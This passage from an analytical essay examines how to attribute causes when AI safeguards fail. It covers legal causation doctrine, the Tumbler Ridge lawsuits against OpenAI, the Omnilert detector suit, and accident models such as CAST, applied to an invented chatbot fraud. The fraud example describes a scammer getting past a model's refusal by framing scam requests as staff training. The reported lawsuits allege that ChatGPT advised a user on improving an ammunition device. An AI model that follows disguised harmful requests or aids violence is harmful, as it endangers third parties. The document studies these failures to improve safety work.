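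This rule suits safeguards against misuse well, because deliberate wrongdoing is the hazard they exist to control. A company that negligently ran a weak fraud filter could not escape liability by pointing out that a fraudster had exploited it. But the rule applies only to a defendant who was negligent, so it does not give the retired police officer who failed to phone 200 strangers a duty to phone them.

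### Hart and Honoré on deliberate acts

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré were more willing to stop at the wrongdoer's choice when tracing the cause of a harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they argued that a free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal chain if the person meant to bring about the harm. On this view, the thief caused the loss in *Stansbie*, and the unlocked door was only a condition that made it possible. An act is not fully free in their sense if, for example, somebody forced the person to do it.

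They did not conclude that the decorator should have won, because they recognised a separate basis for liability, which is giving someone an opportunity to do harm when one has a duty to guard against it. On this approach, the fraudster would be the cause of the losses in the chatbot fraud, but the shop could still be held responsible for providing the opportunity.

According to *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré claimed that judgments of proximate cause often rest on a distinction of fact rather than legal policy, namely the ordinary distinction between causes and "mere conditions". This has some plausibility. Most people would say that an arsonist burned down a house and that the neighbour who left petrol outside did not, without considering who could better afford the repairs.

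But it is hard to see how freedom could change the causal facts. If a gang had forced the thief to enter the decorator's house, the unlocked door would have contributed as much as it did when he entered by choice. We would only blame the thief less, which suggests that the theory is partly about responsibility. Freedom also comes in degrees, whereas under the theory a causal chain is either broken or intact. A calculating fraudster and a teenager in a mental health crisis may both act deliberately without being equally free.

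Nearly every attack on a safeguard is a free and deliberate act, which normally breaks the causal chain. Under that rule, almost no safeguard failure would count as a proximate cause of the harm unless the safeguard's owner had a duty to guard against the attack. The outcome then depends on whether the owner had that duty, and the break in the chain matters little.

*Causation in the law* (Wright, 2001) describes "causal minimalists", some of whom would replace causation with the social goals that they think do or should determine liability. Others would redefine causation in terms of those goals or keep the word as useful rhetoric. Their view is too sweeping, since a court can't make an unlocked door contribute to a burglary if the burglar came in through the window. It is more convincing about proximate cause, because judges who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about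 how far responsibility should extend.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Seven families affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. They allege negligence, defective design, wrongful death, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's government also sued, accusing the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

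As of 5 December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on liability. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of motions that OpenAI filed in September. The company argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and because the witnesses and records are there. Earlier that month, Premier David Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

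The shooter's own choice affects each claim differently. The claim that OpenAI failed to call the police is closest to *Tarasoff*, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the chats and debated what to do. The plaintiffs allege that staff asked company leaders to notify the police and that the leaders refused because doing so would "set a precedent", according to Swissinfo's *Families of victims of the Canadian Tumbler Ridge massacre sue OpenAI* (2026). The suits also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, another executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

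OpenAI can point to large differences from the earlier cases. Unlike a therapist, it was not treating the user, and unlike the officers in *Dorset Yacht*, it had no one in custody. It could close an account but not detain anyone. If the chats did not point to an identifiable victim, the case would also fall outside the narrower duty that California now applies to therapists.

In a separate lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first claim would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already reviewed the user's chats and banned her.

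If a court found that OpenAI had a duty to report her, the Restatement rule would make it difficult to treat the shooting as a superseding act, because violence by the user is the reason for such a duty. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a report would have prevented the attack. So the main disputes on this claim are likely to be about duty and factual causation, and the shooter's free choice will probably matter less.

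OpenAI has said that the shooter evaded its safeguards to open the second account. The plaintiffs reply, in a complaint quoted by The Verge, that she followed OpenAI's own instructions for creating an account after a ban, and that the safeguards "did not fail; they did not exist." The difference matters greatly to a count of safeguard failures, but a negligence court need not treat the two versions differently, because if reasonable care required a safeguard, omitting it is as much a breach as providing a defective one.

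The design claim concerns what ChatGPT wrote, so it depends less on any duty to control the shooter. The plaintiffs say GPT-4o was defective, and they point to OpenAI's 2025 rollback of an update that had made it too flattering and agreeable. In her ruling ordering the release of most of the chat logs, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, The Canadian Press reported. She did not decide whether those responses contributed to the attack.

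The details of the logs will matter here. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that the chatbot praised an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed and gave advice on improving it. If she used the device in the attack, the plaintiffs may be able to connect the advice to particular injuries. If she did not, they will have to prove something harder, such as that the chatbot's encouragement influenced her decision to attack.

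Aiding and abetting is probably the hardest claim to establish, because it normally requires knowing and substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist group's attack by failing to remove the group's content. The case arose under a federal anti-terrorism statute, so it does not settle the question for AI misuse, but it shows how reluctant courts can be to treat a failure to stop someone as help.

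### The lawsuit against Omnilert

Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman shot in the arm at Antioch High School, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026. He seeks compensation, triple damages under Tennessee's consumer protection law, and a jury trial, according to NewsChannel 5. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), by the lawyer Timothy Pastore, sets out the claims:

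| Claim | Defendant | What Henin alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Omnilert | The detector had limitations that could make it fail in an emergency. |
| Failure to warn | Omnilert | The company did not properly disclose those limitations. |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Omnilert | Its marketing promised more than the product could do. |
| Consumer protection violations | Omnilert | The marketing was deceptive. |
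| Negligence | System Integrations | The company installed, configured or positioned the equipment badly. |

Omnilert would have trouble arguing that the gunman's crime was a superseding act, because it sold the product to detect gunmen and a school shooting is squarely within the risk the product was sold to address. Landymore reports in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that the complaint quotes marketing in which the company said such technology could have reduced or prevented the 2018 massacre at a high school in Parkland, Florida.

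Omnilert's public defence is that its software did not malfunction. The company told WPLN News that the district and school officials had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras. One of these was in the cafeteria, but it was pointing at a different part of the room. The same camera later detected guns that police officers had drawn. By this account, the gap in coverage came from the customer's choices. WPLN News reported that Omnilert had yet to answer the suit in court, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

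Omnilert also told WPLN News that, as far as it knew, the gun was hidden until the shooting began. If so, Henin has a problem with factual causation regardless of camera angles, because even a perfect detector on every camera might have raised the alarm only as the gunman fired.

The claims about warnings and marketing could offer a different way to show causation. Antioch had no traditional metal detectors at the time, according to NewsChannel 5. If Henin could show that school officials would have installed them had they understood Omnilert's limitations, the company's statements might be a cause of his injury even if an alert in the cafeteria would have come too late. Nothing made public so far establishes that they would have.

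In a related case, the parents of Josselin Corea Escalante, the student who died, sued the school district for negligence, citing both the attacker's history of violence and the missed detection, Nashville Scene reported. The school board approved a $300,000 settlement, according to NewsChannel 5's *Metro Schools approves $300K settlement for Antioch school shooting victim’s family*. The settlement does not establish which, if either, of those failings mattered.

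### Using legal findings in an incident record

An editor might reasonably wait for a court ruling and then enter the liable party as the cause, since the court's judgment is independent and based on evidence the editor could never obtain. But the ruling would also depend on rules that have little to do with how the event happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the law uses causation mainly to assign responsibility to people who cause harm.

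A record based on liability could omit important causes. In *Smith v Littlewoods*, the owner avoided liability partly because nobody had reported the earlier fires. A record that followed the judgment would list only the vandals, but the failure to report those fires may be the most important cause for someone trying to protect the next empty building.

The chatbot fraud has the same problem. The filter firm has a contract with the shop but no relationship with the 200 victims, who lost only money. Negligence law often gives no remedy for purely financial loss, so the firm might owe them nothing, however bad its filter was. An engineer would still want to know which messages the filter missed and why.

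Legal rules can also require a court to choose one main cause when the facts do not. After the 2021 shooting at Oxford High School in Michigan, families sued school staff, some of whom had allegedly known about the attacker's interest in guns. Michigan Public (2023) reported that a judge dismissed the claims against them because the attacker's decision to fire was "the one most immediate, efficient, and direct cause". The ruling concerned the immunity of public employees, and ordinary negligence law can hold several parties responsible. But a database entry that copied the ruling would omit the staff's part in the events, just as a taxonomy that allows only one main cause can omit a filter's part in an AI incident.

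The best argument for keeping liability and incident records closely linked is that it gives companies a reason to fix their safeguards. A database entry causes OpenAI or Omnilert some embarrassment, but 37 claims could cost a great deal of money. Lawsuits can also produce facts that volunteer editors have no power to demand. Outsiders will be able to read most of the Tumbler Ridge chats because plaintiffs sued and a judge rejected OpenAI's request for secrecy.

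The four students suing over Omnilert's false alarm at Kenwood High School are seeking a court order as well as damages. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, they want the court to bar the county and its schools from using the system or similar ones until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Because Henin is suing over a missed gun and these students are suing over a false alarm, Omnilert can't protect itself just by making the detector more or less sensitive.

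Liability can also discourage monitoring, as a duty to report every miss would. The "precedent" that OpenAI's leaders allegedly feared would give the company a reason to read fewer chats. Courts can reduce this incentive by holding companies to what they *should* have known, as *Tarasoff* does for therapists. That works only if judges can say how much monitoring is reasonable, and chatbot companies, unlike therapists, have no settled professional standard.

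Lawmakers have dealt with a similar conflict over repairs. Henin's lawyers say that Omnilert toned down its marketing after the shooting, and they treat this as an implicit admission that the earlier claims were misleading. Pastore explains that evidence of later safety measures is generally not admissible to prove liability, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. An incident record, by contrast, should put the repair near the top so that other schools and companies can copy it.

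The record can include the lawsuits without adopting their conclusions. One field could list each case's claims, defences and current stage, and another could list the contributing factors with the evidence for each. If a court later sends the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia, only the first field would need to change.

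## Root causes and accident models

An investigator listing the contributing factors behind a safeguard's failure starts with some idea of how accidents happen, known as an accident model. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that everyone who looks for causes uses such a model, perhaps without realising it, and that it affects which causes they name. For example, an investigator who pictures the chatbot fraud as a row of falling dominoes will look for one to remove, while one who pictures it as a loss of control will ask why the shop's manager thought it was safe to turn the filter down.

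### Dominoes and slices of cheese

Heinrich, whose ratio of near misses to injuries nobody can check, described an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. The first two stood for a worker's background and personal faults, the third for an unsafe act or a physical hazard, and the last two for the accident and the injury. In this model, a manager who removes the unsafe act or hazard prevents the injury.

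The chatbot fraud fits the domino model easily. Its dominoes are the attempt, the chatbot's compliance, the filter's miss, the sending of the messages and the losses. The filter firm can remove the miss by updating its filter to recognise the refund messages. This fix is quick and cheap, and it stops anyone from using the same text again. But the firm will not have learned why its filter passed the text, or why the shop had no other safeguard behind the filter.

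*Human error*, by the psychologist James Reason (2000), compares a system's layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, and harm follows only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces the model's development over about ten years and credits John Wreathall with directly influencing it.

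The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier, such as short staffing or a poor procedure, and they may do no harm for years. Reason thought that nearly all accidents involve both. In the chatbot fraud, the model's compliance and the filter's miss come closest to active failures, although no person committed them. The manager's decision to turn the filter down is a latent condition. The agent framework of Ezell and colleagues draws on an aviation scheme that was developed from Reason's model.

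Leveson objects to the idea that the holes line up by chance. Reason had written that the odds of finding a gap in every defence at once were very small, which is true only if the layers fail independently. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed at least 2,000 people in 1984, the refrigeration unit, the vent scrubber, the flare tower, the water sprays and various instruments were all out of operation at once. Most of this followed from management's decisions, many of them made to save money, so an engineer who multiplied the separate failure rates would have mistaken it for a freak coincidence.

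People can easily make the same mistake with AI safeguards by assuming that they fail independently. Suppose a model writes 10 percent of the disguised scam messages that people request, and a filter passes 10 percent of scam messages in general. If the two fail independently, one request in 100 gets through both. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also make the resulting message harder for the filter to detect. If the filter passes 60 percent of the scam messages that the model writes, six requests in 100 get through.

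Reason's concept of latent conditions partly answers this objection, since one bad decision can open holes in several slices. Misuse poses another problem for the model, because a fraudster who keeps trying new wordings is lining up the holes on purpose. A low failure rate in random testing is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will stop a persistent attacker.

### The *Herald of Free Enterprise*

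On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The British government's page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, five more than the inquiry had confirmed in its report that September.

The first explanation was that the assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. An investigator using the domino model of accidents could have stopped there and recommended that the company discipline him.

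The formal investigation, led by the judge Sir Barry Sheen, found that the bosun had been on the car deck but did not think closing the doors was part of his duties. The chief officer was supposed to make sure somebody closed them, but the company also expected him on the bridge before departure, so he left while they were still open. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Under the ship's standing orders, he could assume that all was well unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did.

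A warning light on the bridge would have shown the captain that the doors were open. Another of the company's ferries had sailed with its doors open in 1983, also because an assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Captains later asked for indicator lights, but managers ashore refused, joking that the company already paid someone to shut the doors. The company fitted lights to the sister ships within days of the disaster.

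*Engineering a Safer World* sorts the causes by their distance from the sinking. The closest causes are events, such as the open doors and the chief officer's early return to the bridge. Next are the conditions that allowed those events, including a high spring tide, a loading ramp poorly suited to the ship, and the officer's wish to leave on time. The most distant causes are the owner's need for ships that could load and accelerate quickly to compete, and management's pressure on officers to keep to the schedule.

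Even the list of events depends on who draws it up. In Leveson's book, the first officer failed to check the doors, but a diagram in her slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, shows the bosun failing to check them.

Sheen concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. He also found that the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun, who had overslept, were all seriously negligent, and he suspended the two officers' certificates. His account of the sinking therefore added the managers' failures to the causes without removing the crew's.

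The inquiry could trace the accident to the managers' decisions because it had their memos. For the chatbot fraud, the equivalent evidence would be the emails in which the shop and the filter firm discussed the filter's setting. A database editor working from news reports can usually identify only the immediate failure, such as the bosun being asleep.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), comes from control theory. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, often because the process model is wrong. The captain of the *Herald*, for example, had a process model in which the doors were shut, and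 no feedback that could correct it.

Under STAMP, an accident can happen without anything breaking. Leveson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its software blocked the thrust reversers whenever the plane was in the air. The plane was skidding on a film of water, so the sensors did not register the landing, and the software blocked the pilots' command to brake, as it was designed to do. The filter in the chatbot fraud may also have met its specification, in which case someone looking for a broken part would find none.

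In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson presents the model as a way for engineers to go beyond blame and learn about all the factors in an accident, including social and organisational ones. Comparing it with a simpler method makes it easier to judge whether it helps with misuse that a safeguard missed.

### A barrier analysis of the chatbot fraud

In a barrier analysis, an investigator names the hazard and the people it threatens, then lists every barrier that stood, or should have stood, between them. For each barrier, the investigator records whether it was present and whether it worked. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of Chris Johnson's handbook on incident reporting, describes the method as a way to broaden and deepen a chart of events.

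In the fraud, the hazard is a persuasive scam message and the people at risk are the 200 victims. Suppose the developer also monitors conversations, and its system flagged this one after 60 people had paid.

| Barrier | Present? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | Yes | No. The model accepted the staff-training story. |
| The shop's filter | Yes, with its sensitivity turned down | No. It passed the messages. |
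| The developer's monitoring | Yes | Partly. It raised a flag, but the fraud continued. |
| Human review of unusual messages | No | – |
| The messaging service's spam filter | Yes | No. The messages looked like ordinary refund notices. |

This record is better than most taxonomies allow because it has a line for every safeguard, including one that was missing. It also makes some repairs clear. The developer can train the model to be warier of requests presented as training exercises, and the shop can restore the filter's old setting and have someone review unusual messages.

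But the old setting also blocked genuine refund notices. If the shop simply restores it, the complaints will return, and a few months later somebody will probably turn the filter down again.

### The same fraud under CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. It has nine steps, which analysts need not finish in order. *Engineering a Safer World* demonstrates them on Citichem, a fictional chemical plant where rainwater gets into a storage tank and the resulting gas cloud kills more than 400 people. To apply them to the fraud, we suppose the investigator interviews staff at all three companies.

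1. Identify the system and the hazard. The system consists of the developer, the shop, the filter firm and the software they run. The hazard is that the chatbot supplies fraudulent messages to someone who will send them.
2. State the safety constraints. The chatbot must not write messages that trick people into paying. If it does, somebody must find out in time to warn them.
3. Draw the control structure, showing who is responsible for each constraint and what feedback they get. The developer trains and monitors the model, the filter firm supplies and updates the filter, and the shop's manager sets its sensitivity. The drawing has a gap, because no feedback about missed scams reaches the manager.
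4. List the events leading to the loss. These are the five events from the attempt to the payments, plus the flag.
5. Analyse the lowest level of the system. Leveson means the physical plant, which here becomes the software. The filter gave the messages a risk score of 62 out of 100. It used to block anything above 60, but the manager had raised the limit to 75.
6. Move up the structure and find out why each controller allowed the level below to go wrong. The table below gives the answers.
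7. Examine communication and coordination. The developer's flag went to the shop's technical contact, who dealt with outages and forwarded it to the filter firm. The firm took it for a copy of something the shop was handling. The developer assumed that the shop would act, since only the shop knew its customers.
8. Look for changes over time. The manager had raised the limit three times in a year, by five points each time. Nobody reviewed the changes, and no single one looked dangerous.
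9. Generate recommendations. The companies should test the filter on the shop's own messages, name one person who must respond to flags, and send the manager a regular sample of what the filter lets through.

In the sixth step, according to the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an analyst records for every controller its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context that explains those actions, and the flaws in its picture of the situation.

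| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Why it seemed reasonable | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's manager | Set the filter's sensitivity | Raised the limit from 60 to 75 | Thirty customers a week complained about missing refund notices, and nobody reported a scam | The filter was catching the scams |
| Filter firm | Supply a filter that works for the customer | Never tested it on the shop's traffic | It did well on a large public set of scam emails | The shop would run its own trial before launch |
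| Developer | Train the model to refuse fraud | Trained it to help with staff-training exercises | Many shops had asked for this | Every shop would have a good filter |

The barrier analysis recorded that the filter failed. Only CAST showed that nobody had ever tested it on the kind of message the shop sends, and that the manager heard about every false alarm but none of the misses. The barrier analysis also recorded that the flag had no effect, but not that nobody was responsible for it. Leveson describes the same problem in Walkerton, a Canadian town whose water supply became contaminated with *E. coli*. Three public bodies were supposed to follow up on inspection reports, and each assumed the others were doing it.

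The three increases in the limit closely resemble a change made at Bhopal. The plant's operating manual required refrigeration to keep the chemical at 5°C or below, with an alarm at 11°C. To save money, managers switched the refrigeration off and usually stored the chemical at almost 20°C. They then raised the alarm's threshold to 20°C, which stopped the alarm but removed the early warning.

A careful investigator could reach some of these findings with a barrier analysis, by asking why each barrier failed and then what caused that. CAST makes those questions harder to skip. Because the case is invented, it only illustrates how the methods differ and is not evidence that CAST finds more in real investigations.

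#### Why the decision seemed reasonable

Most accident reports lack the table's fourth column. Leveson criticises a report on a chemical tank overflow that injured several workers. The report concluded that the evidence "should have been sufficient" for the control room operator to realise that the tank was filling. But the operator had closed the valve, the control panel showed it as closed, and the flow meter showed no flow. One level alarm was broken. The alarm that did sound had gone off falsely about once a month and had never before signalled anything serious.

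The investigators pointed out that the operator could have called up data showing the trend in the tank's level. Leveson replies by citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between data that exist somewhere in a system and data that a busy person would see. The same distinction applies to the filter's scores. The shop's logs contained all the scam messages, each with its score of 62, but the manager had no reason to read thousands of messages the filter had passed.

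An investigator who applied this approach to the Tumbler Ridge case would start with what OpenAI's leaders could see in June 2025 and what their threshold required them to do. The investigator would not treat the shooting eight months later as evidence that the danger had been obvious.

This sympathy has limits. In the Citichem example, a property developer campaigned against an emergency leaflet for residents for fear it would hurt sales, and explaining that decision does not excuse it. Leveson also advises investigators to assume that most people have good intentions, but the fraudster plainly does not. The method can still handle misuse, because an analyst can treat the fraudster as a disturbance that the controllers had to withstand, much as the Citichem analysis treats the rain. Leveson's definition of an accident also includes deliberate losses. Union Carbide's lawyers blamed the Bhopal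 accident on sabotage instead of a worker's mistake, and Leveson answers that the distinction matters for liability but not for understanding why the plant was so vulnerable.

Treating AI misuse like a natural hazard such as rain goes a little too far, because a fraudster can adapt to a repair. A recommendation from CAST therefore needs a further check of how an attacker would respond to it.

### Where the search backwards stops

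All of these investigations work backwards from a loss and could go back further. The engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the causes people find after an accident depend on a pragmatic "stop-rule" for when to end the analysis. Investigators treat whatever they have reached at that point as the root cause.

*Engineering a Safer World*, drawing partly on Rasmussen, gives several reasons why people stop:

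- They reach a familiar kind of event, or a departure from a standard, which seems a good enough explanation.
- They reach something they know how to correct.
- They run out of information. This often happens at a human action, because it is hard to trace causes back through a person's mind.
- The next step would embarrass the organisation or is politically unacceptable.

In 1994, American fighter jets mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The official report noted that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the radio frequency required in the no-fly zone, which made them look partly at fault. An independent account went one step further back and found that the American commander had exempted helicopters from that rule, so the pilots had been following orders.

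In the chatbot fraud, each company can stop tracing the causes at a point that is convenient for it. The developer can stop at the fraudster's lie, the filter firm at the manager's setting, and the shop at the filter's score, and none of them would have to write anything false. A database editor can also stop searching after finding a code that fits, because the form has no further box to fill in.

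Some critics conclude that there is no root cause to find. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that investigators construct causes rather than discover them, and tend to find what their methods lead them to look for. Dekker and Pitzer's (2015) list of safety "myths" includes the beliefs that investigators can find root causes and that better barriers create greater safety.

The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, is good evidence for Hollnagel's view. A pilot who had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer. That selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the one wrong entry:

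- The pilot did not check what the change would do to the flight path.
- The captain entered it without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The chart identified the beacon as "R", but the computer did not.
- The computer gave no sign that its first suggestion was not the nearest beacon.
- The airline had not trained its pilots to expect duplicate identifiers.
- The company that supplied both the charts and the database had not told airlines how they differed.
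- No worldwide standard governed such databases.

All seven are plausible, and an investigator's choice of one as the cause would reflect their own outlook as much as the crash.

But all seven explanations can be true together, and they rest on facts that nobody constructed, such as the letter the pilot typed. Hollnagel's argument is a strong reason not to single out one fact as *the* cause, but a weak reason to doubt the facts themselves. At Bhopal, either water got in while a worker was washing pipes or a saboteur put it there, and no method of analysis could make both true. Similarly, if the filter gave the scam messages a score of 62, it was running, and a record that attributes the fraud to a switched-off filter is wrong.

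#### The case for stopping at something correctable

Stopping at a cause that can be corrected also has a practical defence. Investigators have limited time, and the causes of any event go back indefinitely, so this rule at least ends the search somewhere useful. A draft NASA procedure that Leveson quotes defines a root cause as the first action or failure to act, along the chain leading to a mishap, that "could have been controlled systematically" through policy, practice, procedure or individual compliance. Similarly, *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* reserves "root cause" for what threatens future safety and uses "causal factor" for what characterises a single incident. Under either definition, the untested filter is a root cause and the fraudster's childhood is not.

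CAST also needs such a rule. The Citichem analysis starts with the tank and moves up to the plant's managers, the city council and finally the residents, whom it faults for not attending public hearings. Leveson adds that a full analysis would also cover the state and federal governments. She concedes that the method may produce more recommendations than a report can practically include, and that there is no algorithm for choosing among them. An analyst who does not pick a root cause therefore still has to rank the recommendations, and Leveson expects politics to influence that choice too.

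Few companies could interview three organisations about every scam message that slips past a filter. According to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), regulators want more rigorous analyses of underlying causes, but also want operators to prioritise which incidents and near misses to investigate. For most misses, an hour-long barrier analysis is probably the better use of a company's time. CAST makes more sense when a miss led to serious harm, or when the same kind of miss keeps happening after repairs.

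The defence justifies stopping an investigation, but leaves open whose ability to correct things should count. If the filter firm investigates, it will find feasible corrections in the filter, because that is what it controls. On the *Herald*, a crew member could have corrected his own behaviour and the company could have fitted a light. An investigator who stopped at the first feasible correction would have stopped at the crew. A better rule would require investigators to consider what each party could have changed before stopping, and to record why they stopped where they did. Readers could then see whether the investigation ended for lack of evidence, for lack of money, or because the next person to examine had commissioned the report.

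### How accident investigators report causes

Transport investigators have argued about these questions for decades, and their reports follow two broad patterns. US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to establish the cause or probable cause of each accident it investigates, so its reports include a short statement of probable cause, often followed by contributing factors. The statement ranks the causes without settling liability, because US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

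For the chatbot fraud, a statement in this form might give the probable cause as the failure of the model and the filter to stop a disguised request. It could then list the manager's changes to the limit and the flag that no one was responsible for as contributing factors. The advantages are that the board has to commit to an answer, the public gets a short one, and statisticians have something to count.

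The drawback is that readers may remember only the first cause listed. In 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during take-off from Chicago. Slats, which help a plane stay in the air at low speed, then retracted on the damaged wing, and the plane crashed. The NTSB's report listed the vulnerable slat design as a contributing factor, but *Engineering a Safer World* states that the board blamed only a "maintenance-induced crack" and not the design error that let the slats retract. If a leading expert can overlook a cause because it came second, a casual reader of an incident database probably will too.

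Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a country's accident report may list causes, contributing factors or both. Australia's Transport Safety Bureau lists contributing factors without naming one as the probable cause, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board puts causes and contributing factors under a single heading. The annex also makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. Britain moved towards a similar separation of investigation from blame at sea after the *Herald* sank. Sheen's inquiry had both explained the sinking and punished the officers, but the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which Britain set up as a result of the inquiry, investigates only to prevent further accidents.

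ICAO's definition of a contributing factor is looser than the but-for test. A factor contributes if removing it "would have reduced the probability" of the accident or made the consequences less severe. This definition suits misuse. If the fraudster had another chatbot open, nobody can prove that a working filter would have saved the 200 victims, but an investigator may still be able to show that it would have made the fraud less likely.

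Australian reports also have a separate heading for other factors that increased risk, which covers dangers that investigators found but could not connect to the accident. If the developer's flag had arrived a day after the last victim paid, nothing the companies did with it could have helped those 200 people, so their handling of it would not be a contributing factor. Three companies would still have let a fraud warning pass between them without anyone acting on it, and a report could record that under the Australian heading for the next shop to read.

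## Whether the party blamed changes what gets fixed

An incident record can list every contributing factor, but a headline or a budget request usually has room for only one. If companies and governments mostly fix the factor named first, it matters which of the four candidates in the chatbot fraud gets the blame, because each suggests a different fix.

| Cause named | Likely repair | Who must act | Who benefits | What it leaves unrepaired |
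|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | Retrain it on refund scams | The filter firm | Customers of every shop that uses the filter | The model still writes scams, and a shop can still turn the filter down |
| The model | Train it to refuse such requests | The developer | Customers of every product built on the model | The fraudster can use another model or write by hand |
| The shop | Restore the filter's setting, or limit what the chatbot can write | The shop | The shop's own customers | Other shops have the same weaknesses |
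| The fraudster | Ban, arrest or prosecute | The companies, police and courts | Anyone this fraudster might have targeted, with any tool | The next fraudster finds the same opening |

Arresting the fraudster is the only fix that also protects people from scams written by hand. The shop's fix protects the fewest people, but it may be the most thorough, because a chatbot that can only choose from prepared answers about orders can't write a scam, however a user disguises the request. The filter firm can't do much until somebody sends it the messages that got through, and a shop facing 200 claims may be reluctant to send them.

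Each party also has reasons to prefer that someone else make the fix. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives examples from the AI Incident Database. An algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, and the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor it. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had provided the articles.

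Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes how the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. But the airline had already said it would update the chatbot when it refused the refund, so the ruling shifted the loss to the airline but apparently didn't change what it planned to fix.

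Sometimes the response stops at the person blamed. Popchanovska and colleagues traced five records of American lawyers who had filed court papers citing cases that AI tools invented. Judges imposed financial penalties in several of them, and one law firm dismissed the clerk who had prepared its filing. None of the five records mentions any restriction on the tools, though the developers may have made changes that the news stories did not cover.

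Lawmakers tend to focus on the perpetrator in deepfake cases too. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The police had no images to examine and struggled to identify who had made them. One 14-year-old victim and her mother campaigned for new laws, and the state committed to drafting a bill against creating and sharing such images. Richards and colleagues found that legislative efforts after deepfake incidents aimed almost exclusively at perpetrators and overlooked social media companies, which let people share the images without revealing who made them. The Westfield case was a partial exception, since a federal bill would also have required AI tools to label their output.

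A deployer's fix can be just as narrow. Detroit police changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but their new safeguards did not bind any other police force.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most kinds of misuse can't be fixed in the model, though blaming the model is attractive because one developer's fix would reach thousands of products at once. Like Hoffmann, they point out that a phishing email can look just like an honest one. The malicious part is the attachment or linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse every phishing request only by refusing to write emails at all.

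They make the same argument about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of the questions a would-be attacker needs answered are about ordinary biology, and true but misleading stories can do more damage than false ones. They cite research that found a 50-fold difference for vaccine hesitancy. None of this requires a jailbreak, so even a model whose refusals worked perfectly would help with misuse that looked like legitimate work.

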